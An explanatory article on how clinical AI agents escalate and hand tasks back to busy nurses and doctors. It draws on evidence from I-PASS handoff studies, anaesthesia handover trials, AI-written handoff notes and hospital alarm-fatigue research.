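# Handoffs from clinical AI agents to overloaded staff

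## What it means for a clinical AI agent to hand a task back

A clinical AI agent is a software system that carries out several steps of a clinical task, using tools or talking to patients, whereas older medical software gave a single prediction. In 2026 such agents answer nurse lines, renew prescriptions, take histories before appointments and check records for errors. An agent has to pass the work to a nurse, doctor or pharmacist when a request is outside what it is allowed to do, when it has too little information, or when the patient may be in danger. That person usually has other patients and has often spent the day dismissing warnings that needed no action. Whether the transfer makes the patient safer depends on when the agent hands over the case, what it passes on, who receives it, and what happens if nobody answers.

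### What an agent does that a risk score or a chatbot does not

Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, distinguish clinical AI agents from risk scores, rule-based alerts and chatbots by function, whatever algorithm they use. An agent tracks a patient over time, works towards a clinical goal and takes actions within limits that the institution sets. These actions include writing documentation, sorting messages, coordinating referrals and escalating cases to clinicians. By contrast, a risk score estimates a probability from a patient's data, such as a 12% chance of kidney injury within two days, and the reader decides what to do. A rule-based alert fires when a value crosses a fixed line, and a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next. Because escalation is one of an agent's actions, handing work back is part of its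 job, and it can do this well or badly.

Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, describes how an agent works in a loop. It observes something, picks an action, uses a tool, receives the result and revises its next step. The language model (the kind of model that runs ChatGPT) often doesn't run the tool itself. It writes a structured request, such as a lookup of the patient's last blood test, and a surrounding program, which Ahn calls the harness, runs the request and returns the result. The harness also holds the permissions, so a hospital can put a rule like "never renew an opioid" there, and the rule applies whatever text the model produces.

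The structure around the model matters a lot. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), 802 American adults talked to either a plain chatbot or an agent built on the same model. The agent led its users through set tasks: gathering the background, building a ranked list of questions for the doctor, and writing a summary. It did better than the chatbot in both blinded clinicians' ratings and the patients' own reports.

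Agents differ considerably in how much they may finish alone. The Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is putting a voice agent on its nurse triage line at all eight locations, after a pilot in which the share of calls going straight to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds, Hughes reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (2026). In Utah, Doctronic's agent handles renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from starting a new drug, handling controlled substances or changing a treatment plan. In the pilot's first phase, the agreement also requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request.

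The third task is history-taking. At a Boston primary care clinic, AMIE, a conversational system from Google, interviewed 100 patients by text up to five days before an urgent care visit, and the clinician then received the transcript and a summary. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had a physician watch every chat live, ready to stop it if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress over the conversation, possible clinical harm, or a request from the patient to stop. No chat needed stopping. But AMIE was never responsible for calling for help, because a physician was already watching. Assigning a physician to each conversation is sensible for a first study but would defeat the purpose of a nurse line.

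### A call at 18:50

In a hypothetical case, a patient calls a nurse line at 18:50, ten minutes before the shift change, and an AI agent answers. The patient takes a blood thinner, has had a fall, and now feels dizzy.

Blood thinners make bleeding harder to stop. A fall can cause bleeding inside the skull, which may build slowly and at first cause little more than dizziness or a headache. Dizziness also has many harmless causes, and it may have caused the fall. The agent can read the medication list and ask questions, but it cannot examine the patient. The nurse who could take the call is finishing the day's work, and the nurse who will be there at 19:05 does not yet know about this patient.

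The agent could do several things here that have similar names. *Abstention* is declining to answer or act, whether or not anyone is told, as when the agent tells the patient that it cannot advise on falls and ends the call. *Deferral* is the agent's decision to leave the case for a human to complete, for instance by putting the patient on a call-back list. An *escalation* is a deferral in which the agent requests human attention within a stated time because the patient may come to harm. A *handoff* is the transfer of the case, with its information and the responsibility for it, from one party to another.

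The Joint Commission (2017), which accredits American hospitals, defines a handoff as "a transfer and acceptance of patient care responsibility achieved through effective communication". The definition concerns human caregivers, but acceptance is also needed when an AI agent hands back a task. If an agent escalates a case at 18:52 with a fifteen-minute limit, and the message goes to someone who has gone home, there may still have been no handoff by 19:20. The transfer is complete only when a named person accepts the case in a recorded *acknowledgement*. Until then, responsibility rests with the institution in general, and in the evening there can easily be no individual handling the case.

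The agent returns the task with a *handoff message*, which gives the reason for the transfer, the facts, what the agent has already done, and the request to the clinician. A message can include all the facts but leave out the request. A nurse who reads "patient on anticoagulant, fall, dizziness" then has to work out whether the request is for a call-back, an ambulance or just a note in the chart.

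### Five ways to pass a case on

The same case can reach a clinician in quite different forms, and they differ most in what follows if the clinician does nothing.

| Form | What reaches the clinician | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Live transfer | The patient, on the line, now | The patient waits on hold or hangs up |
| Blocking alert | A message that the clinician must deal with before work can go on | The task on the screen stays stuck |
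| Advisory alert | A message that the clinician can ignore | Work goes on as if there had been no message |
| Item in a review queue | An entry in a list, for whenever someone gets to it | The entry gets older |
| Draft awaiting a signature | An order, note or reply that looks finished | Nothing goes out |

A draft is the safest of these against wrong actions. Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026), in *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, want it as a hard boundary in primary care, with no message sent to a patient without documented human review and no AI draft entered in the legal record until a human signs it. But a draft offers no protection against delay. If nobody signs a renewal, the patient goes without tablets.

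A system can also be set up to act unless a clinician objects. PHTI, an American institute that assesses health technology, sorts blood-pressure prescribing systems into four levels of autonomy. At level 1, a device shows the readings and the clinician decides. At level 2, the software recommends a change of dose and a clinician must approve it. At level 3, the patient receives dose changes directly from the software, which follows an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only if a reading crosses a safety threshold. Level 4, with no clinician oversight, is still hypothetical. If no clinician responds, the treatment stays the same at level 2 but changes at level 3. Safety at level 3 therefore depends on the threshold being set correctly and on somebody responding when a reading crosses it.

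### The person who receives the case

Most writing about clinical agents describes the sending side of a handoff, but the person on the receiving side is in the middle of something else. A nurse on a triage line may have one caller on the phone and two waiting for a call back, while a colleague stands at the desk with a question. With each interruption, the nurse has to drop a half-finished thought and pick it up again later. Near the end of a shift, the nurse also has to pass every open case to a successor, which research on handoffs between humans has long treated as a weak point. The Joint Commission's *Take 5* puts the number of handoffs in a typical teaching hospital at more than 4,000 a day, not counting any from AI agents.

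The agent also competes for staff attention with bedside monitors, pharmacy software, the laboratory and the patient portal, and a threshold for sending messages that looks reasonable for one system may be unbearable when five use it. Some agents start work without being prompted. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* gives the example of Ochsner Health, where agents continuously review the patient panels of primary care providers. Others work outside office hours, when the fewest people are available to take over what the agent cannot finish. Kayser reports in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (2026) that Amazon's phone agents can now handle several requests in one call during those hours.

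Filtering can also move work without removing it. At Duke's endocrinology division, hundreds of portal messages a week used to go straight to physicians and other providers. The division set up a team of triage nurses to intercept them, which spared the providers but, according to Duke's health-innovation institute, DIHI, shifted a substantial workload onto the nurses. An agent that screened the messages first could handle the easy ones, but the nurses would be left with a higher proportion of hard ones and would also have to check the agent's work. Miura and colleagues call that checking a "verification tax" and argue that it grows as AI text becomes more fluent, because a polished draft hides its omissions. Their commentary doesn't measure the tax, but assigning someone to do the checking and setting aside time for it is a modest demand.

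*Review capacity* is the number of handed-over cases that staff can examine properly in a given time. If each case takes six minutes, a nurse working without interruptions can review ten an hour, and any additional cases wait or get only a quick look.

Two habits make staff more likely to only glance at a handoff. *Alarm fatigue* is a slower or weaker response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. This bias also applies when the machine flags nothing, so a nurse may assume that an unflagged call is harmless.

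### Counting right and wrong handoffs

Suppose a nurse line takes 1,000 calls a week, 20 of which need a nurse immediately. If the agent escalates 18 of them, its *sensitivity*, the share of cases needing a human that it hands over, is 90%. The other two calls are *missed escalations*.

Of the 980 remaining calls, the agent keeps 882 and escalates 98. Its *specificity*, the share it keeps of the cases that don't need a human, is also 90%. The 98 calls it escalates are *unnecessary escalations*, meaning the agent could safely have finished them.

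The nurse receives 116 escalations, of which 18 are real. The *positive predictive value*, the share of escalated cases that did need a human, is about 16%. The agent's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, yet more than five in six escalations are false alarms because emergencies are rare among the callers. If 200 of the 1,000 calls were urgent, the same agent would reach a positive predictive value of 69%. A vendor who quotes only sensitivity and specificity therefore leaves out what share of the nurse's escalations will be real.

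*Calibration* is how closely the probabilities behind the agent's decision match how often the outcomes occur. If an agent puts the chance of serious harm at 10% for each of 100 calls, about 10 of those calls should turn out to be serious. If 30 do, the agent understates the risk, and any cut-off that a hospital bases on its probabilities will be wrong. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, make the general point that the clinical value of a predictive model depends on its calibration, how common the condition is, the cut-off, and the consequences of false positives and false negatives. High accuracy on old records is not enough to establish any of these.

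### Too little and too much

An agent can hand over too little or too much. Consider a patient on a blood thinner who calls at 18:50, dizzy after a fall. If the agent says that dizziness after a fall is common and that rest will help, the patient goes without care and bleeds overnight. If the agent escalates every caller who mentions dizziness, the patient reaches staff as the ninth such case of the evening, with nothing to distinguish the case from the other eight.

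In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) describe a hypothetical agent that monitors patients on warfarin, a common blood thinner. The agent tracks a blood test of how slowly the patient's blood clots. It notifies a clinician immediately of critical values and marks borderline ones for scheduled review. The risks they list include alert fatigue from over-reporting and critical changes missed because of badly set thresholds.

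Reducing one of the two failures tends to increase the other because dangerous and harmless cases overlap over the phone. A patient with a brain bleed can sound better than one with a harmless dizzy spell. The agent estimates the risk of each call and escalates those above a cut-off. Suppose the hospital lowers the cut-off on the line with 1,000 calls, so that the agent catches 19 of the 20 urgent ones instead of 18. More harmless calls would also exceed the cut-off, and unnecessary escalations might rise from 98 to 196. On these numbers alone, most people would accept 98 more false alarms to catch one more emergency, since a missed brain bleed is far worse than 98 short reviews.

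The calculation assumes that the nurse examines every case as carefully as before. At six minutes each, 116 escalations take about twelve hours of nursing time a week, and 215 take more than twenty-one. If the line does not have those extra hours, the nurses will spend less time on each case, including the 19 real ones, and may overlook an emergency that the lower cut-off was meant to catch. Past some point, handing over more cases means more are missed, because the nurses overlook them.

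Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other, while better information can reduce both. For example, asking whether the patient hit their head separates some of the calls that sounded alike. But it has to be the right kind of information. Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, points out that a low-grade fever can signal a life-threatening infection in a patient on chemotherapy, and that a fall in the number of calls reaching nurses doesn't show that decisions are safer. The number can fall by the same amount whether the phone line filters out appointment requests or fails to pass on calls about fevers.

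## Observational studies and trials of handoffs between clinicians

If an agent asks a dizzy patient whether they hit their head, the answer helps only if it reaches the nurse who takes over. Doctors and nurses hand over this kind of information at every shift change, and they lose much of it. Researchers have recorded these conversations, counted the omissions and tried to reduce them. Nearly all the senders in these studies were human, but an agent's message has to reach the same busy people.

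### What drops out at a shift change

Auditors at Dongola Specialized Hospital in Sudan watched doctors hand over patients and noted what they mentioned. The outgoing doctor stated how ill the patient was in eight of the first 37 handoffs and gave a summary statement in four, according to *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine*.

Dongola has few resources, but richer hospitals have the same problem. Starmer, Spector and O'Toole (2022), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, studied residents (doctors in specialist training) at 32 hospitals. Before any training, 20% of spoken handoffs and 10% of written ones contained all five key elements.

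Misunderstandings are harder to count than omissions, because a recording captures what the outgoing doctor left out but not how the incoming doctor understood the rest. The usual check is for the receiver to repeat the plan. Before training, receivers at those 32 hospitals did this properly in 31% of spoken handoffs. In the rest, a misunderstanding could easily have gone unnoticed until somebody acted on it.

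Responsibility gets lost too, because a handoff may transfer only part of it. The British definition that Agha-Mir-Salim, Alberto and colleagues (2025) quote in *Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* covers "some or all aspects of care". If the day doctor orders a scan and goes home before the result arrives, the day and night doctors can each assume that the other is watching for it. Software designers have mostly worked on other problems. Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of handoff technology and counted 80 stated reasons for using it. Three were about who is responsible or in charge, compared with 19 about standardising information.

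Evenings and nights add to the risk. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* points out that the doctor on night duty covers more patients, doesn't know most of them and has less supervision from senior colleagues. A nurse who starts at 19:00 and finds an agent's escalation from 18:52 is in much the same position.

### The five elements of I-PASS

I-PASS is a format for handoffs that the paediatrician Amy Starmer and her team developed in 2011. The letters stand for five elements.

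*Illness severity* is a word or two, such as "stable" or "unstable". It comes first because a nurse with eleven open cases has to decide which to look at now. For the patient who called at 18:50, "possible emergency" would come before the medication list.

The *patient summary* explains why the patient is in hospital, what has happened so far and what the clinicians think. When Starmer's team evaluated handoffs, they accepted a summary if it covered at least three of five parts: a summary statement, the events before admission, the course in hospital, the current assessment and the active plans.

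The *action list* contains the remaining tasks. Evaluators gave no credit for an empty list. If no tasks remained, the sender had to write that down, since a receiver cannot tell whether an empty list was intentional or forgotten.

*Situation awareness and contingency planning* covers what may go wrong and what to do if it does. For the dizzy patient, it might read, "If she becomes drowsy or vomits, send an ambulance without waiting for the call-back." Here too, a sender who expects no trouble has to say so.

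The last element, *synthesis by receiver*, is the only one the sender cannot complete alone. The person taking over repeats the main points and the plan, and asks about anything unclear.

Many hospitals instead use SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. ISBAR adds an introduction. SBAR suits an urgent phone call, as an agent's escalation is, because the caller has to end with a recommendation. But it has no letter for contingency plans or for the receiver's part in the handoff. The evidence for such mnemonics is mixed. Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues cite a systematic review in which some studies of standardised handoffs found better outcomes, others found no clear effect, and a few found worse ones.

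### Nine hospitals before and after I-PASS

Starmer and colleagues (2014) provide the best-known evidence for I-PASS in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*. They introduced the program on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They counted errors for six months, spent six months on training, and then counted again during the same months of the following year. At each hospital, a research nurse searched the records five days a week and collected reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

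Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm from medical care fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. The residents' spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient with the new format, compared with 2.4 before.

A before-and-after comparison with no untrained group cannot separate the effect of the training from other changes at the hospitals. Starmer's team reduced this risk by having the hospitals start at three different times, so a single outside event could not easily explain the fall. Harm that better care could not have prevented also stayed about level, at 3.0 events per 100 admissions before the training and 2.8 after, as one would expect if the training made the difference.

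Other details make the result less certain. The nurses who collected the incidents knew which period they were in, and the two doctors initially agreed on only about 70% of classifications. Errors in history-taking and physical examination fell from 43 to zero, which looks more like a change in how people classified incidents than an effect of better handoffs. At one hospital, errors fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall reduction would be about 17%. At another, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0, perhaps by chance, even though handoffs had improved there too.

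A reduction of 17% would still be worth having, but its cause is much less clear, because the researchers introduced the mnemonic together with six other things. The residents also had a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play and a computer module. Senior doctors learned to teach the method, observed handoffs and gave feedback, and each hospital ran a campaign to keep the method in use. A vendor who arranges an agent's message under the five I-PASS headings has copied only the mnemonic, so a hospital can infer very little about that product from the 23% figure.

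Medication errors, the largest category, fell only from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100 admissions, a difference that could be due to chance. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a better message format will make an agent's prescription renewals safer.

The study also suggests that ineffective handoffs cause less than 80% of serious medical errors, the popular figure repeated in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine*. If that figure were right, a programme that improved handoffs this much should probably have cut errors by more than a quarter. Starmer's team attribute two in three of the most serious events to failures of communication, which include much more than handoffs.

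### The later rollout

The 32-hospital study took I-PASS beyond children's wards, to adult medicine and to community hospitals. Starmer and colleagues again compared handoffs before and after.

| What the handoff contained | Spoken: before | Spoken: after | Written: before | Written: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five key elements | 20% | 66% | 10% | 74% |
| A high-quality patient summary | 39% | 81% | 29% | 78% |
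| A high-quality contingency plan | 29% | 78% | 24% | 73% |
| A high-quality synthesis by the receiver | 31% | 83% | – | – |

The gains were similar for adults and children and in both types of hospital. Reported harm related to handoffs fell by nearly half, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). This is weaker evidence than the smaller reduction in the nine-hospital study, because the count depends on what people choose to report, and staff who have just been trained in handoffs may judge them differently.

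Better handoffs don't always lead to measurably better patient outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of nine quality elements were still better 18 months after the training, but readmissions and several complications did not change significantly. A readmission after a hip operation has many causes, and a poor handoff is rarely the main one, so these outcomes may be too remote from the handoff to show a benefit.

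Most of this evidence also comes from residents, who are used to being taught and observed. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* raises the question of whether more experienced doctors would keep using the handoff method. The same question applies to triage nurses who have worked a phone line for twenty years.

### Handoffs during anaesthesia

If handoffs lose so much information, patients who are handed off should do worse than patients who aren't. Researchers can check this in surgery, because an anaesthetist sometimes passes an unconscious patient to a colleague partway through an operation and leaves.

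*Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) covers 13 studies of hospital records and one randomised trial. The largest record study, by Jones and colleagues (2018), included 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario. For 5,941 of them, one anaesthetist took over completely from another during the operation. Within 30 days, 44% of these patients had died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the others.

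The two groups differed in many ways, so Jones and colleagues weighted the records to make them comparable in length of operation, urgency, type of surgery and existing illnesses. This reduced the gap in harm between the groups from 14.1 percentage points to 6.8. If the handoffs caused the remaining gap, one more patient came to harm for every 15 handoffs.

The randomised trial, HandiCAP, did not find that handoffs worsened outcomes. Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality*, assigned 1,817 patients at 12 German centres to have a complete handoff or none. All had serious existing illness and were due for major surgery of at least two hours. The same combination of death, readmission or serious complications occurred in 30% of patients with a handoff and 33% of those without. Death rates were 2.1% with a handoff and 3.4% without,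 and 22% of patients in each group had serious complications. None of the differences was statistically significant.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The trial's margin of error runs from 6.8 percentage points in favour of handoffs to 1.9 points against, and the Ontario estimate of 6.8 points against is far outside it.

The most likely explanation is that, in ordinary practice, an operation gets a handoff when it runs past the end of a shift. At the hospitals in *Handover of anesthesia care is associated with an increased risk of delirium*, the day shift passed on operations still running between 3 and 4 pm, and the night shift took over those that ran past 10 pm. An operation that should have ended at 2 pm but was prolonged by heavy bleeding therefore gets a handoff because it went badly. In Ontario, operations with a handoff lasted 321 minutes on average, and those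 without one lasted 199. Weighting by duration helps, but it doesn't separate operations that were planned to be long from short ones that ran long because something went wrong. Adjusting for the factors that Jones and colleagues could measure removed half of the gap, so the factors they couldn't measure probably account for some of the rest.

The German handoffs also took place in good conditions. In a talk summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials, Meersch explained that the trial left out nights and weekends. A supervising anaesthetist was responsible for three or four operating rooms, so someone who knew the patient could stay when the doctor in the room changed. In Canada, by contrast, an anaesthetist typically looks after one patient directly, and much of what that doctor knows about the patient can be lost when they leave. No centre in the German trial had a standard handoff protocol,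 but the researchers told the outgoing doctors what information to pass on.

The other record studies fit this explanation fairly well. In heart surgery, two Canadian studies linked a handoff to adjusted figures for death that were 43% and 50% higher. The second, *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults*, followed 102,156 patients in Ontario. Two American heart surgery studies found an increase of about 15%, which in one of them could have been due to chance. American anaesthesia teams often include both a doctor and a nurse anaesthetist. However, this comparison covers only a handful of studies, and Zou and colleagues found no clear difference in effect between levels of staff handing over.

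Several large American studies covering all types of surgery found either an 8% or 9% increase in the odds of a bad outcome or no increase. HandiCAP was too small to rule out an effect of that size. So the trial and most of the record studies may not disagree much, and the large Ontario effect is the exception.

Zou and colleagues nevertheless report a pooled increase of 44% in deaths and complications combined. This figure deserves little weight. An average must fall between the numbers that go into it, and only the smallest of the eight studies, with 927 patients, had an adjusted increase as high as 44%. The calculation may have used the raw counts, which would bring back the differences between patients that the original researchers had tried to remove.

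On balance, a well-run daytime handoff probably does little harm, even to very sick patients. The German anaesthetist who took over could see the patient and the monitors, and a supervisor was responsible for the room. An agent's escalation at 18:50 has few of these advantages, because the nurse on the phone line has only a message and the patient may have already hung up.

### Handoff notes written by AI

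Researchers have also begun to use AI to write handoff notes. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used AI to generate notes from the records of 1,600 emergency patients for the teams that would take over on the wards. Clinicians rated the AI notes 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.36 and 4.50 for physicians' notes.

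The reviewers found no critical risk to patients. Freeman reports in a trade article that the errors included missing information and faulty logic, and that fewer than 10% could have caused significant problems. Hartman is the chief executive of Abstractive Health, which makes such software, but this conflict of interest is unlikely to explain a result that favored the physicians.

Those ratings are for older models. A later South Korean study, summarised by the urgent-care journal JUCM, compared emergency department discharge notes written with and without AI. Notes that physicians wrote with AI help scored higher than manual notes for correctness (4.38 against 4.20) and completeness (4.23 against 4.03). The AI drafts scored even higher for completeness (4.34) before physicians edited them. Discharge notes have different readers from handoff notes, but the old gap in writing quality has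 probably closed.

Errors of judgement may be harder to eliminate. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025), researchers at a New York hospital used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write I-PASS summaries for 50 emergency patients. The clinicians on shift gave the summaries a median rating of 4 out of 5 and raised safety concerns in 6% of cases. Six of their comments concerned missing medications, laboratory results or other essential details, and in eight they disagreed with how the model described the patient's stability, vital signs or tests. Stability is the first element of I-PASS and determines how quickly the receiver looks at the rest. The researchers asked only the clinicians sending the patients, so it is unknown whether the doctors on the wards would have noticed these problems.

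Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues found 53 studies in a search that ended in January 2024, none of which had put AI into clinical use for handoffs. Most of the technology was simple, such as checklists in the electronic record, but it had problems that an AI agent could share. In three studies, researchers warned that automatically filled forms can copy old errors forward, and in three, they warned that electronic handoffs give the receiver fewer chances to ask for clarification.

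*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system at several Taiwanese hospitals that drafts the sections of a nursing handoff in the ISBAR format. The system's developers found that the biggest problem with the old process was manually collecting, checking and copying data from different record systems, which is a sensible job to give to software.

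At Children's Health in Dallas, an AI tool rewrites surgeons' notes for the nurses who receive children in intensive care after an operation. In the most recent comparison, nurse researchers there evaluated 117 summaries, Hagland (2026) reports in *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test*. The AI versions did better than the surgeons' own in seven of nine qualities, including thoroughness, usefulness and internal consistency. They spelled out abbreviations and used plain English, but took longer to read. They were also not always accurate or up to date, and some passages made nurses wonder whether they reflected what the surgeon had meant.

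Poor accuracy and timeliness are a problem in a handoff note because the reader can't detect them from the text. A nurse can see that a summary is disorganised, but has to open the chart to find out that it gives yesterday's dose. Busy clinicians often overlook errors in AI text. The Dallas team presented their results in a conference talk and gave no error rates, so it isn't clear how often such errors occur. They also measured nurses' opinions of the summaries rather than what happened to the children.

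### What an agent can supply and what needs a person

An agent can probably take over most of the patient summary. It can collect facts from several record systems, as the Taiwanese software does, and after a phone call it has the patient's own words. AMIE already prepares a summary for the doctor before a visit. The agent can attach a time and a source to each fact to guard against stale information. It also has to fit the summary to its reader, since a pharmacist and a triage nurse need different things from the same call. For this reason, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues expect handoffs between different professions to be harder to automate.

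The AI agent can handle part of the action list. The program that runs it can log every tool it uses, so the agent can list what it has done and what is still open more reliably than a tired resident can. It can also put a nurse's name next to each open task, but the nurse still has to accept the task.

Illness severity and contingency plans need more caution. An agent can propose both, and its proposals may be good for common problems. But it has not seen the patient, and the New York clinicians disputed this kind of judgement. A contingency plan also depends on local facts, such as whether a doctor is in the building tonight, so someone who knows those facts should confirm the plan before anyone relies on it.

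The synthesis has to come from the receiver. Many systems have an "accept" button, which gives the case an owner but doesn't show that the owner has understood the handoff. A nurse who replies "I'm calling her back now, and if she's drowsy I'll send an ambulance" has shown both ownership and understanding. An agent could ask for such a reply, compare it with the plan and point out what is missing. This seems technically easy, but the studies of AI-written handoffs tested only the notes, not the conversation.

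Questions also matter because they bring out what the sender never thought to include. If the nurse asks whether the patient hit their head and the agent never asked, the only useful answer is that it doesn't know, since a plausible guess would be worse than no answer. An agent could have one advantage over a human sender, because it can still answer from the transcript at three in the morning, when the day doctor has gone home. The nurse needs to ask the patient about anything that isn't in the transcript, which is a good reason to keep an urgent caller on the line.

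On the nurse line with 1,000 calls and 116 escalations a week, a spoken handoff of 2.5 minutes for each escalation would take nearly five hours of staff time a week. About four of those hours would go to the 98 patients who did not need a nurse. A hospital that wants its nurses to repeat every plan back therefore has to reduce unnecessary escalations first, or the nurses will soon acknowledge every handoff without repeating the plan.

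## Field studies of alarms and alerts in hospitals

Long before AI agents, hospitals had machines that interrupted staff far more often than necessary. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a heart rate crosses a limit, and record systems show a warning when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Researchers have counted these alarms and filmed how nurses respond, which gives some idea of how staff will treat an AI agent whose escalations are usually unnecessary.

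### 187 alarms per bed per day

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

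Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 audible alarms for six heart rhythm disturbances and found that 89% were false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. One patient, whose heartbeat gave only a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads, set off 45% of these alarms. But even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too.

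A correct alarm can also be useless. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, usually needs drug treatment in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. The monitors correctly detected 168 episodes, excluding those of one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, and only 12 lasted that long. Researchers therefore use the term *non-actionable* alarms, which includes correct alarms that require no response.

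Some of the noise came from the hospital's own settings. The hospital had set its monitors to sound an alarm for a heart rhythm that guidelines say needs no treatment, although the manufacturer's default is to show only silent text. This alarm sounded 4,361 times. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, while the alarm limit was 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days.

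Drew and colleagues didn't measure how staff responded to alarms, but they describe a patient who died at a prestigious hospital in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing.

### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours in patients' rooms at a children's hospital. Of the alarms about a child's condition, 13% in intensive care and 1% on a general ward were actionable. When an alarm sounded with no staff in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window. They compared that time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

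| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: modelled response time | Ward: modelled response time | Ward: time until nurses had answered 90% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 25 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 45 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 64 min |

The steady rise fits the idea that false alarms teach nurses to ignore a monitor. However, the median response on the ward hardly changed, at 9.8, 11.6 and 8.3 minutes for the three levels. After more false alarms, ward nurses still answered a typical alarm about as fast, but they left some for an hour. The study was also too small to adjust for workload or illness, and a nurse may well be busier when caring for a child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours.

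### Reminders in primary care

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined alerts in the medical record. Over three and a half years, 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received 1.27 million reminders (for example, to offer a flu vaccine) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

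Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of accepting any given reminder, which would reduce a 20% acceptance rate to 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year was five percentage points higher. The number of patients or visits a year made no clear difference.

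Clinicians did not seem to tire of new reminders. Ancker and colleagues followed six reminders from the time they were introduced, and acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccine reminder. By late in the season, many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

Ignoring reminders may also partly explain why some clinicians receive more of them, and more repeats, if an ignored reminder comes back at the next visit. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed it again 88% of the time.

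Other evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override. They also cite a study where the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

### Distrust, workload or good judgement

When a nurse doesn't respond to an alarm, the nurse may have learned to distrust a monitor whose alarms are mostly false, may have too much else to do, or may have correctly judged that the alarm can wait. The remedy depends on the reason. Fewer false alarms would restore trust, more staff would relieve an overloaded nurse, and a nurse who already judges well mainly needs enough information to keep doing so.

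Real emergencies are the best test of whether nurses are choosing well among alarms, because a nurse who has stopped trusting the monitor will be slow to answer those too. In a larger study in 2017, Bonafide's team filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours. The nurses' median response time was about ten minutes (Becker's Hospital Review, *Study: These factors impact nurse response time*), but they answered actionable alarms in less than a minute on average (Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*).

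Becker's Hospital Review reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. This is good evidence that most slow responses on that ward were sensible, though it rests on few emergencies.

Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes and those with two or more in 10.6 minutes. Responses also slowed slightly with each hour of the shift. These findings are better evidence about workload than the New York study's, because a clinician's yearly visit count is a poor measure of how rushed any particular visit was.

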